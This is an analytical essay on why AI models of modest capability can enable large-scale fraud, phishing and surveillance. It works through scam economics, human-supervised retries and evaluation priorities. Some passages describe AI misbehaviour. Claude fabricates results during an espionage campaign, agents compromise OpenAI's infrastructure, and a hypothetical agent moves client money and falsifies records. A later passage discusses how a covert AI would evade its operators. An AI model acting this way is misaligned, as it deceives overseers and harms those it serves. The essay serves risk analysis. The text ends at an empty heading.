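# Why modest AI capability can be enough for large harm when people misuse it

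## The claim and the terms it needs

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is its use by people who want to harm others, for example through fraud, surveillance, covert propaganda or phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up money or passwords). Fraud and propaganda consist mostly of simple tasks, such as writing plausible messages, answering replies, translating, and reading strangers' online posts to decide whom to approach. An AI system can do much of this work without being exceptionally capable or able to run the whole scheme. Debate about dangerous AI, however, tends to centre on the strongest systems and what they might do in expert hands or on their own.

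Hence the claim that modest AI capability can be enough for large harm. It has three parts:

1. AI models well below the best available already help people do serious harm through scams, phishing, surveillance and influence operations.
2. Such misuse takes less ability than an AI system would need to become dangerous on its own.
3. Evaluators, the people who test AI models for danger, should therefore change what they measure.

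Each part could be false while the others held. The first would be false if AI gave criminals little they did not already have, and some evidence suggests this. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels and found little disruption from AI so far. AI had mattered mainly in activities that were already heavily automated, such as running social media bots and manipulating search rankings, and in some romance scams. Beginners gained little from it. They also regard runaway AI as the wrong thing to worry about, so Hughes and colleagues would rank everyday crime as the greater concern while doubting that AI has yet made such crime much worse.

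Even if AI-assisted fraud is widespread, the ordering in the second part could also be wrong, because systems might begin to act harmfully on their own at a lower level of ability than anyone expects. The advice to evaluators doesn't follow automatically from the rest of the claim either. Someone could accept that weak models help fraudsters and still want limited testing time to go to the strongest models, because they think a catastrophe is worse than many cases of fraud.

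### Misuse, autonomy and uplift

Misuse risk is the risk that people will use an AI system to do harm. For example, a man might have a chatbot write text messages that pretend to be from his neighbour's bank. Autonomy risk is the risk that an AI system will do harm by acting on its own, against or outside its operators' intentions. For example, a bookkeeping agent might move a client's money without instructions and then falsify the record. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as sending emails or running programs.

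*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research with advisers from over 30 countries, makes much the same distinction, separating malicious use from loss of control. Loss of control is the extreme case of autonomy risk, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. According to the report, a system would need several abilities together for this to happen, including carrying out complex plans over long periods and staying in operation when people try to shut it down. It would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people's wishes. The man with the chatbot doesn't need the machine to have any of these, because he supplies the purpose and the plan himself.

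Uplift is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than without it. Marginal uplift is the gain beyond what the person could already get from search engines, existing tools or hired help. Suppose a woman who knows no Spanish has to write to a landlord in Madrid. A chatbot gives her a fluent letter in a minute, so the uplift is large compared with having no help at all. The marginal uplift is small, because a free translation program would have done almost as well. Researchers can measure marginal uplift, for example, by giving one group of people an AI system and another group only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups do the same task.

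A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a given kind of harm becomes feasible or calls for new safeguards. For example, an AI model reaches the threshold for writing scam letters when its prose no longer strikes the reader as odd, and further improvement in its writing adds little to the scam. Some AI companies have set their own thresholds in published safety policies.

Safeguards are the training, filters and account monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping with harm. For example, a chatbot may decline to write a blackmail note, and the company may close the account of a customer who keeps asking for one. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), an earlier update to the same survey, explains that developers combine several safeguards so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. Even so, sophisticated attackers in tests got past safeguards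 about half the time when they had ten attempts.

How much safeguards can do depends on who holds the model. A model's parameters are the numbers, often billions of them, that it acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Many companies keep their models closed, which means they hold the parameters on their own computers and let customers send in requests. These companies can cut off a customer or withdraw a feature. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anybody can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the developer of such a model cannot revoke the copies, by default does not see what people do with them, and cannot prevent users from training the safeguards away. Bengio estimated that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by less than a year, and some useful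 open-weight models are small enough to run on consumer hardware.

### Modest compared with what?

Modest competence means being able to do single short tasks acceptably but not being reliable enough to complete long tasks alone. For example, an office temp might write a decent letter, but no manager would leave them in charge for a week.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so models soon lose the label. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which researchers used in several of the main experiments on misuse, were frontier models in 2024. As of December 2026, they are far behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the capability index of the research group Epoch AI (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). By January 2026, several open-weight models of roughly 32 billion parameters already ranked above Claude 3.5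 on Chatbot Arena, a public league table in which users vote on answers (Puri, 2026, *Small models, big threats*).

The testing organisation METR gauges the distance by sorting tasks according to how long a human expert needs for them. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, it would grow nearly fifty-fold in two years. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November 2026. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

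If a 2024 model was good enough for some deception in an experiment, the cheap models of 2026 very probably are too. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people took GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation, and there is little reason to think its successors write less convincingly. But if a 2024 model failed, we can infer almost nothing from that failure about the models a swindler can get today.

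It also affects the comparison with autonomy risk. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for as long as loss of control would require. The best agents at the time reliably finished some tasks that take a programmer half an hour. Ten months later, that description of the best agents is out of date. But an agent with about a 50% chance of finishing a week's work is still far from working reliably alone, and none of the six models that Hong tested on Epoch AI's real work tasks met the group's standard for an employee. The second part of the claim is about which threshold comes first, so it could be true even if the strongest models had passed both.

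### Two meanings of large harm

Harm can be large because many small losses add up, or because a single event is catastrophic, such as a deliberately started epidemic. The claim is mainly about harm that accumulates from small losses.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) measures this first sort of harm by tallying the complaints that victims send to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Reported losses for 2025 came to $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). Fraud that relied on the internet made up $17.7 billion of that. The average loss across the million or so complaints was roughly $20,000, which is enough to ruin many households but too small to show up in national statistics. Investment scams caused the largest losses, at $8.6 billion. Business email compromise, in which a fraudster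 poses as a boss or a supplier to redirect a payment, cost $3 billion, and romance scams cost $929 million.

Nobody knows how much of this involved AI. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* reports that victims mentioned AI in 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. That figure leaves out cases in which the victim did not notice the AI or did not mention it. It also does not measure marginal uplift, because a fraud that used AI might have worked just as well without it. Bengio and colleagues describe the same gap for AI-assisted crime generally, with plenty of documented cases but hardly any systematic data on how common or severe they are. There is no comparable count for surveillance and propaganda, since a person whom the police have secretly profiled has no loss to report.

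Misuse can also be catastrophic. Several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This is a misuse risk, but building a working weapon takes many difficult steps, and the claim does not imply that modest AI capability is enough for that. In the second part of the claim, "such misuse" means fraud, phishing, surveillance and influence operations, which can require little capability even if weapons require a lot.

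### From a forecast to a test

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which reports the conclusions of an Oxford workshop and the research that followed it. They start from two ordinary properties of software. An AI system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. It is scalable if adding computing power or making more copies lets it do the task many more times. A working face recognition system is both, because running it on many more cameras costs much less than hiring people to watch the screens.

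Brundage and colleagues predicted that cheap labour of this kind would expand existing threats. More people could carry out a given attack, those who already could would attack more often, and more targets would be worth attacking. Their main example was spear phishing, which uses deceptive messages tailored to each recipient. It works better than generic phishing, which sends many people the same message, but somebody has to research every target. Generic phishing is profitable despite very low success rates because the messages cost so little to send. If software did part of the research and writing, attackers could reach more people without losing as much effectiveness, and might not even need to speak the victim's language. Brundage and colleagues applied the same reasoning to surveillance, where the labour is analysing what the state has collected, and to targeted propaganda.

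They also expected AI to play a central part in security problems well before it could outdo people at everything, much as it had found commercial uses without being able to replace most workers. The second part of the claim nearly restates this. But they were making a forecast, which they illustrated with invented scenarios and made conditional on defenders failing to keep up.

Kapoor and colleagues asked for the evidence that a forecast leaves out. Their subject was open-weight models, and their standard was marginal risk: the extra risk that society runs because of these models, compared with closed models or with older technology such as web search. They proposed six steps for establishing it, which look like this for spear phishing:

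1. Identify the threat. Who would send the messages, by what method and with what resources? A lone fraudster and a government agency are different problems.
2. Establish the existing risk. How much spear phishing goes on without the model?
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters and fraud laws.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given the answers so far. A filter that catches a malicious email will often catch it whether a person or a machine wrote it.
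5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, including with AI of their own.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or become cheaper.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse, one for each kind of harm, against these steps and found six incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but that it cannot show by itself that open-weight models have made society less safe.

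Their two trial runs gave opposite results. They found little marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had good tools for this and defenders could use the new ones too. That was in early 2024, and Bengio and colleagues have since described growing evidence of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in real cyberattacks. For fake sexual images of real people, the marginal risk was already considerable. This was the clearest harm they found, and it came from some of the least advanced technology they reviewed. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open-weight image models let people without any skill make them of a particular person, and many of those models could run on a laptop or a phone.

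The framework also applies to closed models if one changes the baseline, and it helps avoid confusing marginal uplift with marginal risk. Marginal uplift is what the attacker gains, while marginal risk is the added harm to others that remains after filters, banks, police and wary recipients have stopped what they can. An experiment can establish uplift by showing that an AI system writes better phishing emails than a person does, but that result doesn't show how many more people would lose their savings.

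## Why attacks can pay when almost all of them fail

Generic phishing pays because its messages are so cheap that very few of them need to work. A short formula makes this exact and extends it to other attacks on large numbers of people. Suppose that a fraudster approaches N people and that each approach costs him c, whether it works or not. A share p of these people pay, and he keeps v from each of them. He also has a fixed cost F, for equipment and the like. Then:

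profit = N(pv − c) − F

When N is large, F adds little to the cost per target, so the attack pays if pv is greater than c. If we ignore F, the share of attempts that must succeed for the attack to pay for itself (the break-even success rate) is c/v.

Suppose, for illustration, that a successful fraud brings in $500 and each attempt costs $2. The fraudster then needs one success in every 250 attempts to break even. If an attempt costs two cents, one in 25,000 is enough. A man who writes each message himself, at $2 a message, and persuades one recipient in 400 loses an average of 75 cents per attempt. A language model that persuades only one in 5,000, at two cents a message, makes an average of eight cents per attempt, or $80,000 from a million people before fixed costs. So a model can make an attack profitable by lowering the cost of each attempt, even if it is less convincing than a person.

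The formula fits attackers who want money. A government that spies on its critics or spreads propaganda can run at a loss, but a lower c still lets it reach more people on the same budget.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million emails

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how low a success rate can get in practice. They studied Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that obey a criminal's orders) whose owners used it to send spam. The researchers inserted their own machines into the chain that relayed these orders and changed the links in some of the emails, so that anyone who clicked arrived at a harmless copy of the advertised website. They could then count visitors and attempted purchases.

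The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Over 26 days, Storm's computers tried to send 347,590,389 of the altered emails. Mail servers accepted roughly a quarter of them, and spam filters caught many of those. The site had 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors went on to the purchase page. Kanich and colleagues counted each of the 28 as a sale, or one for every 12.4 million emails. The orders would have come to $2,731.88.

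The campaign's profitability depended on the cost of sending the emails. Spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million emails, so a customer would have paid over $25,000 for the campaign. With an average order of just under $100, the customer would have needed about one sale per 1.2 million emails to break even, which is ten times the rate the campaign achieved. Advertisers usually had to split the revenue with the pharmacy, so they actually needed about twenty times the campaign's rate.

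Yet Storm went on sending pharmacy spam. Kanich and colleagues suspected that its owners were running the campaigns for themselves. If so, their main expense was the labour of two or three good programmers, which would put nearly all their costs in F and leave c close to zero. The researchers had altered only about 1.5% of Storm's output, and they estimated that the whole botnet could bring in about $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam. They called this speculation, and strongly warned other researchers against applying their success rates elsewhere.

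Storm did all this without AI, and sending an email already cost less than a hundredth of a cent, so AI can do little to make attacks of this kind cheaper. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that generating a tailored email with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, costs 0.2 to 0.4 cents. That is more than spam costs but far less than paying someone to research and write the email.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

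*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) divides attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets. A scalable attack, such as spam, costs almost the same however many people it reaches. A non-scalable attack takes effort for each person, so doubling the number of targets about doubles the cost. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2014) classes spear phishing as non-scalable because of the research it takes. It also argues that most types of attack are non-scalable, although scalable ones fill everyone's inbox.

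Many attacks that look easy turn out to be unprofitable for this reason. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) try to explain why most internet users come to no harm when so many are careless. In one of their examples, a customer uses her dog's name as the password for a bank account holding $100. A thief who knew this could take the money, but he doesn't know which customers have done it. Suppose that 1% of customers use their dog's name, and that software can discover the dog's name for 1% of customers and the bank username for 1%. The thief then gets into one account for every million customers he tries. If a hundred thieves try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each makes an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per customer tried.

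The careless customers are safe because there are too few of them for an attacker to recover the cost of finding them. Florêncio and Herley call this a sum-of-effort defence, because an attacker who targets a crowd faces the combined precautions of everyone in it, which also protect the people who take none.

AI could weaken this protection by making the search easier and more successful. A simple program might miss the dog's name in a photo caption where a language model would identify it. If software could find the name and the username each for 10% of customers instead of 1%, the thief would get into one account in 10,000, a hundred times as many as before.

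Spear phishing with a language model is still non-scalable by Herley's definition, because twice as many messages use twice as much computing. But this hardly affects the attacker's profit if the computing costs a fraction of a cent per person. A lower cost per attempt also makes more people worth attacking. Herley pointed out that targeted attackers reach few people, so they need victims with more money than average. If one attempt in 100 succeeds and each costs $20, the attacker must get more than $2,000 from a victim to make a profit. If each attempt costs 20 cents, the attacker needs only a little more than $20.

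### Why an implausible email can earn more

Some frauds begin with a scalable attack and continue with a non-scalable one. In the classic Nigerian scam, the first email promises a share of a fortune to anyone who helps release it, and sending it to huge numbers of people costs almost nothing. But each reply starts a long correspondence that takes up a scammer's time. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why the senders make so little effort to be believed. In one online collection of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned another West African country, although many readers already associated Nigeria with the scam.

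Herley's explanation starts with viable targets, meaning people who will eventually hand over money. Pursuing anyone else takes the scammer's time and yields nothing. Let d be the share of people who are viable, C the cost of pursuing one person, and G the net gain from a viable one. Pursuing everybody pays only if d is greater than C/(G + C). This is the same break-even rule as before, since G is v minus c. If 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring a net gain of 99 times the cost of an attempt for the scammer to break even. Herley guessed that at most one person in 10,000 would fall for the Nigerian scam.

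The scammer therefore has to choose whom to pursue, and he will make mistakes. These mistakes cost him more when viable people are rarer, because there are more non-viable people to confuse them with. In Herley's example, an attacker can tell a viable person from a non-viable one 90% of the time when he compares a random pair, and his net gain from a success is nine times the cost of a failure. His most profitable strategy reaches 82% of viable people if they make up 10% of the population, but only 34% if they make up 1%. A tenfold drop in the number of viable people therefore reduces the number of victims about 24-fold.

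Scammers can't tell in advance who is gullible, so they use an unconvincing email to filter out people who aren't. Anyone who has heard of the scam, looks it up or asks a sensible relative will not reply. A more believable story would attract some more people who would end up paying, but also many who would correspond for a while and then back out. The time spent on those people would cost more than the extra victims paid. Herley had no scammers' accounts to check this reasoning against, but it does explain why skilled manipulators would send such unconvincing emails.

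### When conversation costs almost nothing

A scammer might choose a different email if software holds the conversations. In the invented example below, the scammer sends a million emails for free and gets $2,000 from each victim.

| Opening email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at $0.20 per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible | 200 | 10 | $16,000 | $19,960 |
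| Plausible | 10,000 | 30 | −$140,000 | $58,000 |

The plausible email loses a lot of money at $20 per conversation, but at 20 cents it earns almost three times as much as the implausible one, and three times as many people lose their money. It becomes the more profitable of the two once a conversation costs less than about $4. The software doesn't have to be as good as a human scammer. Even if it persuaded only half as many people, the plausible email would make $28,000, compared with the $16,000 that the human scammer makes from the implausible one.

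Cheap attempts also protect an attacker from bad luck. Herley (2012) describes an attacker who pays $20 per attempt and succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Even if the attack is profitable on average, with a budget of $10,000 he has about a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds a victim. He then can't tell whether he was unlucky or misjudged the scheme. At two cents an attempt, the same budget would buy half a million attempts, enough to find about 500 victims. Low cost matters most to beginners, who have little money to lose and don't yet know what works.

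A conversation with an AI system costs a little money. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of AI models in an online marketplace scam, notes that the scammer pays for every token, the small unit of text by which providers bill. A scam over a small delivery fee therefore makes money only if tokens are very cheap, most of the conversations are with people who will pay, or the fee is large enough to cover the conversations with people who won't.

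Fraud seems to be moving towards conversation. Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, collected 175,430 scam exchanges that people had posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to draw the target into a conversation grew by about 100% a year, while scams that rely on a link grew by 57%. This doesn't show that AI was the cause, because the growth began before capable chatbots were widely available, much of the labour came from compounds that force people to run scams, and some of the increase may reflect more people posting. But it does suggest that scammers find conversation worth the labour it takes. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, put systematised conversation at 87% of the labour in romance-baiting scams, which build emotional trust over weeks and then steer the victim into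 a fake investment.

### Competition among attackers

So far c has fallen while everything else stayed the same, but a lower c also attracts more attackers, and there are only so many people to deceive. In *A Profitless Endeavor*, Herley and Florêncio (2008) compared phishing to overgrazing on common land. Anyone can join in, each phisher takes as much as he can, and the supply of victims recovers slowly. The number of phishers stabilizes only when the average one earns no more than he could by doing something else. According to Dark Reading's *Phishing A Low-Paying, Low-Skills Job*, they concluded that the average phisher earns hundreds of dollars a year, not thousands. Herley told the outlet that phishing pays little because it takes little skill, and that automation lowers the return by letting more people in.

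The same should happen to frauds that anybody can run with a cheap AI model. An early user might do well, but the advantage would shrink as others copied him. This limits what each attacker earns, but the public may be no better off. When c is lower, attackers can carry on at a lower success rate, so they will contact more people before fraud stops being profitable. Total losses could rise or fall, because more attempts catch more people but also make everyone more suspicious. The losses that victims report to the FBI were still rising in 2025, so there is no sign yet that fraud as a whole has run out of victims. Mass attacks also burden people who never fall for them, and Herley (2012) thinks this burden could be many times greater than what the attackers gain.

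### Defenders and fake victims

Anyone who contacts millions of people is easy to notice. Many email providers refuse messages from computers on shared blocklists of known spammers. When Kanich and colleagues watched one such list, most of Storm's computers were already on it, and half of those added later were added within an hour and a half. Scams that work through conversation are harder for automatic defences to detect, because the opening message may be a harmless greeting with no link. The detection tools that Lu and colleagues tested did worst on these scams.

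Herley (2012) proposed sending scammers replies from people who will never pay, because each conversation costs the scammer money. If the scammer in the table received 10,000 fake replies, they would cost him $200,000 at $20 each if people answered them, which would destroy his business. If AI answered them at 20 cents each, they would cost him $2,000. Cheap AI therefore makes this defence much weaker, although defenders can use AI too. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) presents a formal model of AI agents that keep scammers talking to gather intelligence, and examines when scammers could adapt. Such an agent could be useful even if the conversation cost the scammer nothing, for instance by learning which bank account he wanted the money sent to.

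### Getting the money out

A thief who has somebody's bank password still has to turn it into cash. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley argues that this is often the hardest part. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves rely on people called money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on by a method that can't be reversed, often without knowing it is stolen. A mule can make only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. Herley thought the supply of mules was the real limit on password theft, which would explain why stolen logins sold for a tiny fraction of the money in the accounts.

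If it costs m to collect the money from each victim, the break-even rate becomes c/(v − m). In the example from the start of this section, with v at $500 and c at two cents, a collection cost of $300 would raise the break-even rate from one in 25,000 to one in 10,000. If m were more than $500, the attack would lose money even if the messages were free. Mules also limit the number of victims a gang can collect from. A gang that can move only 50 payments a month gains nothing from software that finds it more victims than that.

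Fraud checks work in a similar way. If a bank stops nine out of ten fraudulent transfers, the average gain from a deceived customer falls to a tenth and the break-even rate rises tenfold, however the thief gained access to the account. Florêncio and Herley suggest that banks may get more for their money from better checks than from technology that helps customers avoid being deceived.

These obstacles matter less when a scammer persuades the victim to send the money herself, particularly in cryptocurrency, where no bank can reverse the payment. AI might also make mules cheaper. Criminals recruit many of them through fake job offers and romance scams, as *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* points out, and this recruitment is largely conversation of a kind that a language model can hold.

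## What the human operator supplies

The break-even formula treats each attempt as a single event that works or fails, but in practice somebody has to find a target, write the opening message, answer the replies, ask for money and collect it. A modestly competent model working alone will probably go wrong at one of these steps, but a person using it as a tool can catch the mistake and make it try again.

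Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group, detected in September 2025, that used the company's Claude models to attack about 30 organisations. A handful of the break-ins succeeded. The operators picked the targets, and their software split each attack into small technical jobs. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one phase it worked for one to four hours, and then a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next stage. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. The case shows how little of a person's time the human part can take, but it doesn't show that modest ability is enough for espionage, because Claude was a frontier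 model at the time (it is now well behind Claude Fable 5.2).

A system acting alone would have to do that part too:

| What the operator supplies | What a system acting alone would have to do |
|---|---|
| A goal | Pursue a harmful aim that nobody gave it |
| A plan made of short tasks | Plan the whole job and change the plan when something goes wrong |
| Targets | Decide whom or what to go after |
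| Quality control | Notice its own mistakes and repair them |
| Accounts, money and computers | Get hold of these and replace any that it loses |
| Someone to bear the risk | Keep its operators from noticing and stopping it |

An agent that a company has already deployed has some of what a human operator would supply. The bookkeeping agent from the first section has an account, a computer and access to a client's money. It would still have to catch its own errors and hide what it was doing.

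### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability s, and that one wrong step ruins the task. Left alone, the model finishes with probability s^n. Now suppose that a person checks every step and allows up to k tries. A step then fails only if all k tries fail, so the chance of finishing is:

[1 − (1 − s)^k]^n

If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it has about a 1% chance of finishing a 20-step task alone. If an operator lets it try each step up to twice, the chance is 44%, and with three tries it is 85%. The extra work is small, since 20 steps take about 25 tries on average. To reach 85% without help, the model would have to get each step right 99.2% of the time.

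*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the first formula to work out how long a task can be before the chance of success drops to half. The length is ln(0.5)/ln(s), which is about three steps when s is 0.8 and 86 steps when s is 0.992. The paper also tests models on a long but very easy task. Each model had a list of words with a number for each, and had to keep a running total as the words came up one by one. Almost all the models got the first step right, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it had to answer without reasoning first. Qwen3-32B is an open-weight model from 2025 and far weaker than the best models of December 2026.

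Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, but Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant failure rate roughly fitted METR's data on agents such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a frontier model of early 2025. If the failure rate is constant, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord later concluded that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. However, Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success curves of the kind Ord relied on could also come from failure rates that stay constant or rise within each task, because some tasks are harder than others.

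Retries can't make up for a model that is bad at single steps. If s is 0.5, three tries per step give a 7% chance of finishing the 20 steps, and if s is 0.2, the chance is less than one in a million. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, found that help from a partner also did little for a weak model. They gave five models 397 tasks in areas such as customer service, programming and research, first alone and then with a partner who could answer questions, comment on drafts and approve actions. With the partner, GPT-4.1, a strong model of early 2025, completed an average of 28% of the tasks it had failed alone. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, the figure was 0.5%. Both models are far behind today's frontier. The partner was GPT-4.1 simulating a person, and in some tasks it held information that the model needed, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much a human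 supervisor would help.

### When failures repeat, go unnoticed or do damage

The retry formula assumes that each try is independent, that the person sees every failure, and that a failure has no consequence beyond the lost try.

The first assumption is often wrong, because a model that fails a task tends to fail it again. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's records, in which models attempted the same tasks several times. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task ended the same way, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. The models ranged from GPT-2 to frontier models of 2025 such as GPT-5.

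Suppose each of the 20 steps has a 5% chance of being impossible for the model, and the model gets the other steps right 84% of the time. Its average success rate per step is still 80%, but three tries at each step now give only a 33% chance of finishing, and unlimited tries would give 36%. If the operator does the impossible steps, the chance with three tries rises to 93%.

*ProSoftArena* (2026) measured the effect of such a takeover. Experts watched two models work in a code editor and took control when they saw a serious error. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 7% to 67% for Qwen2.5-VL, an open-weight model from early 2025, and from 27% to 73% for GPT-5. Both models are now well behind the frontier. Qwen2.5-VL with an expert did far better than GPT-5 alone. When the models had to ask for help themselves, they hardly ever did, and their success rates rose only to 13% and 33%.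 *DeskCraft* (2026) found that two newer models, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4, also rarely asked when their instructions were unclear.

The takeover result is tentative because the percentages suggest a sample of only 15 harder tasks. The experts also spent an average of 62 seconds per task helping Qwen2.5-VL, while a person takes an average of 83 seconds to complete a task at this level, across all the programs in the benchmark. The experts may therefore have done much of the work.

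The other two assumptions can be relaxed together. Let r be the share of failures that the operator both notices and can undo, and suppose that any other failure ruins the task. With three tries, each step succeeds with probability s[1 + r(1 − s) + r²(1 − s)²]. For the same model and the same 20 steps, this gives:

| Failures noticed and undone | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 90% | 54% |
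| 50% | 9% |
| None | 1% |

A supervisor who misses one failure in ten therefore loses over a third of the benefit, and people can miss many more than that. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. A supervisor with that catch rate would get the 20-step task done about 7% of the time. Because the researchers planted the errors, the result doesn't depend on how good the model was.

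Some failures are obvious but hard to undo. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, where workers supervised an AI agent that answered customers. When the agent got stuck on a technical problem, a worker could step in and maintain the quality of service, but this was less effective once the customer was annoyed. A scammer would presumably have the same trouble once a clumsy reply had made a victim suspicious.

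Human help can also come too late. In *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026), an agent had to make tools in a game and asked for human help after a set number of failures. The agent was built on Qwen-32B, an open-weight model far below today's frontier. On the harder task, allowing three failures instead of one cut the human share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%, but allowing more than three made the success rate collapse.

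The formula understates what a supervisor adds, because removing errors as they appear also improves the later steps. Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the more they put in, the more mistakes the model went on to make. This happened even with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, two of the largest open-weight models of 2025, but not with Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Removing errors therefore probably helps later steps less with current models, most of which can reason in this way.

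### One success or no mistakes

Like the owners of the Storm botnet, a fraudster can tolerate many failures because no particular attempt has to succeed. An AI system acting covertly against its operators has much less room for failure, since a single visible mistake may expose it.

If each of a fraudster's attempts has a 1% chance of working, he has a 99% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts. But if each action by a covert AI system has a 1% chance of giving it away, the system has less than a 1% chance of staying hidden through 500 actions. The fraudster can therefore do well with a model that usually fails, while the covert system has to be almost perfect.

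The consequences of discovery also differ. In July 2026 OpenAI found that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts, but it could not pause or restrict the spies themselves.

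This asymmetry has limits. People may take a visible mistake for an ordinary bug, and OpenAI's agents had already done the damage when the company found out. Some human attackers can't recover from a mistake either. A gang that has spent months preparing to rob one company could lose all that work if an employee reports a strange email. The asymmetry is greatest for mass fraud and propaganda, where there is always another target.

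### What a novice cannot correct

The main objection is that people can correct an AI's mistakes only if they can judge its work. If so, AI should help novices least with the tasks where they most need help.

*Atria Dawn* (2026), a report by a team that built an AI model with the help of agents such as Codex and Claude Code, gives an idea of what good correction involves. These agents were close to the frontier in the summer of 2026. The team members recalled the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks. The agents recovered by themselves in 23% of cases, and people got the work moving again in 76%. People rarely took over (0.7%). About 35% of the time they supplied missing context or clarified what they wanted, and about as often they worked out what was wrong or changed the method. Diagnosing a failed experiment takes expertise, unlike saying what one wants.

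Other studies suggest the same. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed programmers using Cursor, a coding tool with an AI agent, on 33 software problems. Those who contributed expert knowledge tended to do better than those who only described the setting and left the rest to the agent, though the sample was too small to be conclusive. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a checklist seemed to help scientists find invented facts and faulty citations that they had missed, even in their own fields. In the trial reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), frontier models from 2025 gave people little significant help in completing whole attacks.

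The objection has much less force against fraud, because the victims' behaviour shows the fraudster what works. A man who knows no Spanish can't tell whether his Spanish messages are any good, but he can see whether people reply and send money. In surveillance, an official who asks a model which of 10,000 people wrote an anonymous post may never learn that the answer was wrong. But the error harms whoever the model picked, and a careless or brutal government may not mind.

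Technical skill may also be losing importance in cyberattacks. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that high-risk users now differ from low-risk ones in how they orchestrate the work rather than in technical skill. In September 2026 the company said that elaborate cyberattacks no longer require sophisticated skills, WDBO reported. Both conclusions are about people Anthropic caught, and it described the cases it published in September as the most notable, so we can't infer from them how the average novice fares.

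### When agents need less correction

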